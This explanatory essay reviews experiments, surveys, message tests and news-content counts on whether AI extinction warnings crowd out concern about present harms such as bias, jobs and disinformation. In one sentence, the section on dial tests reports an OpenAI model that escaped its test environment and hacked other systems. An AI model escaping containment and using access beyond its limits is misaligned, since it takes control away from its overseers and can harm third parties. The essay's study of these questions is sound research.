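Critics differ on whom they think talk of extinction distracts. The ethicists in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* thought it distracts the public, and blamed technology leaders and the reporters who ask them for predictions. A House of Lords committee worried that it distracts policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Experiments on members of the public can test only the first claim.

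Extinction headlines can crowd out other concerns only if three conditions hold. First, attention must be limited, so that a reader or newspaper can't give more of it to both extinction and other AI harms. Second, worrying more about extinction must make people worry less about other harms, such as biased hiring software. It could just as well do the opposite, if a frightening article about extinction makes someone take every AI story more seriously. Third, extinction must fill much of the coverage. If 7 of a newspaper's 100 stories on AI harms concern extinction, dropping all seven would free little room for the rest.

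### Replies to the charge

The philosopher Huw Price answered the *Nature* editorial with the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) used commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times that rate. The comparison is loose because AI has no clear equivalent of a single flight.

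Price also argued that people who want to set the danger of extinction aside need a much stronger case than people who want to investigate it, because wrongly dismissing a real danger would do far more harm than wrongly investigating a false one. This is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but a critic can accept it and still think that newspapers give the subject too much. Price wanted one community to work on both short-term and long-term risks, as did Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*.

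*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that extinction talk crowds out other concerns into premises, such as that it leads politicians to legislate for future AI instead of today's, and finds them largely unsupported. It finds that attention to immediate concerns had not fallen, and had sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. But that attention might have grown faster without the extinction talk, and ruling this out requires comparing people who saw extinction headlines with similar people who did not.

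### Five headlines and 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made that comparison in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited participants from the Prolific panel: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part twice.

One group saw five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group saw five about AI's immediate harms, a third saw five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

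Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions:

- Capability: how likely is it that AI will cause this, or be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is it to happen within ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and used all three questions in the third. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

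| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
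| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four false positives (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5).

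The headlines raised ratings of existential risks by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6–7% of the scale's range. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one of those increases was clearly larger than chance could produce. If existential concerns had crowded out worries about present harms, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower. This result is the study's best evidence for the critics, though it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger and each person rated every statement instead of one picked at random. The June estimate of +0.11, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15 and a 95% confidence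 interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A small fall is therefore still possible, but the June data make a fall of 0.42 implausible.

In June, participants in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Bias, misinformation and job losses stayed near the top of the ratings even among participants who had just read five headlines about human extinction.

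Participants answered right after one short exposure, so the experiments can't show what happens after months of such headlines, or whether even the small effect on existential ratings lasts a week. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already displaced other worries, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

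The format of the questions also favors the hypothesis that the worries coexist. A participant can give every risk a 10, whereas a voter or an editor often has to choose. Asking about present harms also reminds people of them. Someone preoccupied with extinction might not have thought of biased software until the questionnaire mentioned it, and would still have rated it highly. A free-recall question would detect this loss of salience, but the published test relies on ratings of named risks. Hoes made a more careful claim than the paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

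### An hour of argument at Harvard

Longer exposure to arguments about extinction might have a larger effect than five headlines. On March 11, 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

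Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, gave the audience the same survey before and after the event, and could match the answers of 89 people. They asked for the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose by one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which does not necessarily mean a rise of 20 points. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher band after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 gave the same answer.

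| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard least about the argument changed their views most, although the groups are tiny and the fall among experts comes from two people. If the same is true of news, extinction headlines should change fewer minds as more people become familiar with the argument.

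The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and before anyone spoke, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The matched results leave out half the audience, and those who sat through the event may have felt some pressure to report more worry afterwards, even anonymously. There was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker whose arguments were being tested.

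After the event, 96% agreed with the statement, and the share who agreed strongly had risen from 73% to 85%. The survey shows that an hour of argument can raise worry about extinction. But nobody asked the audience about bias, jobs or disinformation, so the results don't show whether other worries fell.

### Which warnings move people

Campaigners who have tested messages find that extinction is among the least gripping things to say about AI, which could make it less likely to crowd out other subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

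Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology: people shut out reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The message test shows which themes did badly, but not which explanation is right. Nuclear war is a possible counterexample to all three, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* did move the public. The researchers reply that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. They also point to web searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through years of extinction warnings and rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots.

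These results don't contradict the experiments with headlines, because a theme can fail to mobilise people and still change what they believe. But they make it seem unlikely that talk of extinction crowds out public concern about jobs and children. It may instead set back campaigners who use a rare television interview to deliver their weakest message.

Messages about present harms and future catastrophes can also work together. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal focus groups turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the case for safety rules that worked with men and women on both sides began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then described an OpenAI model that had escaped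 its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure how many people a message would persuade, but the result is consistent with present harms making future ones easier to believe.

### How much AI news is about extinction

In the best available count, doomsday talk did not dominate news articles about AI, contrary to the *Nature* editors' description of it as "dominating debates about AI". For that count, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 16,312 that reported a negative effect of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

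| Category | Share of articles reporting harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The 7% share for existential risk comes to about 1,180 articles, or 2.8% of all the AI articles in the sample. This overstates coverage of extinction, because the category also includes loss of control and AI systems whose aims conflict with human interests. The model misclassified some articles, and the researchers kept only categories in which it found at least 70% of the cases that human coders had found. They could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they looked for, partly because of paywalls. Correcting for these problems would probably not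 raise the existential share from 7% to a majority.

The share was 9.1% in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Voters on the right also choose AI somewhat more often from lists of extinction threats. Their newspapers may have influenced that choice, or may be publishing what these voters already wanted to read.

The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) gives a much larger figure, with "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" appearing in 20% of American articles that report harms. That category covers both extinction and chatbots that don't work well. Within it, right-leaning outlets tended to write about the end of humanity and left-leaning ones about unreliable software, so the 20% doesn't measure coverage of either topic alone.

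Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, followed one newspaper for longer. Articles in the *Wall Street Journal* that contained both an AI term and a word for risk rose from 0.31% of the paper in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. The filter is loose, since the two words needn't refer to each other, but a 25-fold rise means that the space for AI's dangers was not fixed. Stories about present harms could multiply even while extinction got more coverage too. (Other subjects must have lost space, though nobody has shown which.)

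Shen also used software to find recurring narratives in those articles and matched 14 of the narratives to standard categories of AI risk by similarity of wording. None matched the category that includes AI systems escaping control. The newspaper did run stories about extinction, including one about a "godfather of AI" who feared it, but they were too few or too mixed with other subjects to form a separate narrative.

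North American coverage of AI is gloomy largely because news coverage there is gloomy in general. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles on AI drew cautionary lessons more often than those elsewhere, by 15 percentage points. The gap fell to 5 points once Piper and Pearman allowed for how negative the articles were in general. They estimated that 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of the articles on other subjects.

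Counts like these give a front-page story and a short item on page 20 the same weight, so extinction may have had more than 7% of readers' attention. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work Nieman Lab described in 2024, has documented articles that emphasize extinction at the expense of discrimination, inequality and the environment. These may be the articles people remember. The two international counts stop in the autumn of 2024, and Shen's stops in December 2025. Extinction surely took a larger share of AI news in the second week of September 2026, but no published count covers that week.

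### What 272 experts worry about

Whether 7% is too much depends on what the news ought to cover, and experts' priorities are one possible standard. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, consulted 272 AI experts in late 2025 by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may revise. The experts chose, from 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm by 2030:

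- weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8%;
- concentration of power, 23.5%;
- disinformation and influence, 22.1%;
- loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6%;
- dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves, 21.6%.

If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% of them (3 / 24) would have picked each risk, so even the top-ranked risks are not far above chance. The list includes some things that are already happening and others that may never happen, and the experts are evidently concerned about both.

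Extinction was not among the risks experts could choose. The closest option was dangerous capabilities, which covers deception, weapons design and systems that copy themselves, whether a person or the AI is responsible for the harm. About one in five experts chose it, while about one in fourteen articles about harm mentioned existential risk. By this rough comparison, the news gives the most extreme risks less weight than experts do. But choosing three risks out of 24 differs from counting articles, and five years is a short horizon for extinction. In the University College London survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their single greatest worry, which could instead suggest that newspapers give it too much space.

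The comparison is firmer for the other risks because the Delphi study and the six-country news analysis use the same classification. The experts' three most common choices all belong to the two categories that American newspapers covered most, deliberate misuse and socioeconomic harm, so extinction stories had not crowded out coverage of those categories.

### Where attention is scarce

The evidence does not show that extinction headlines crowd out other concerns, either in people's minds or in the news. The evidence about people's minds is stronger because randomised experiments looked for the effect and did not find it consistently, although they tested only brief exposure. In the news, extinction made up too little of the coverage up to 2024 to have displaced much, and nobody has measured what the wave of coverage in September 2026 displaced.

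Governments differ from individuals because a summit has one agenda and a ministry has one budget, so giving more time or money to one topic leaves less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Much of what the *Nature* editors complained about, such as who gets to speak and whether regulation suffers, also concerns institutions, so a survey of newspaper readers cannot refute it.

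The limited evidence from summits is mixed. International AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, as the critics feared. At the Paris summit in 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings, which published an essay welcoming the change on the grounds that resources were limited and other AI risks were more urgent. Extinction's prominence therefore didn't last, but the change of agenda alone doesn't show whether bias, disinformation and lost jobs received the time instead.
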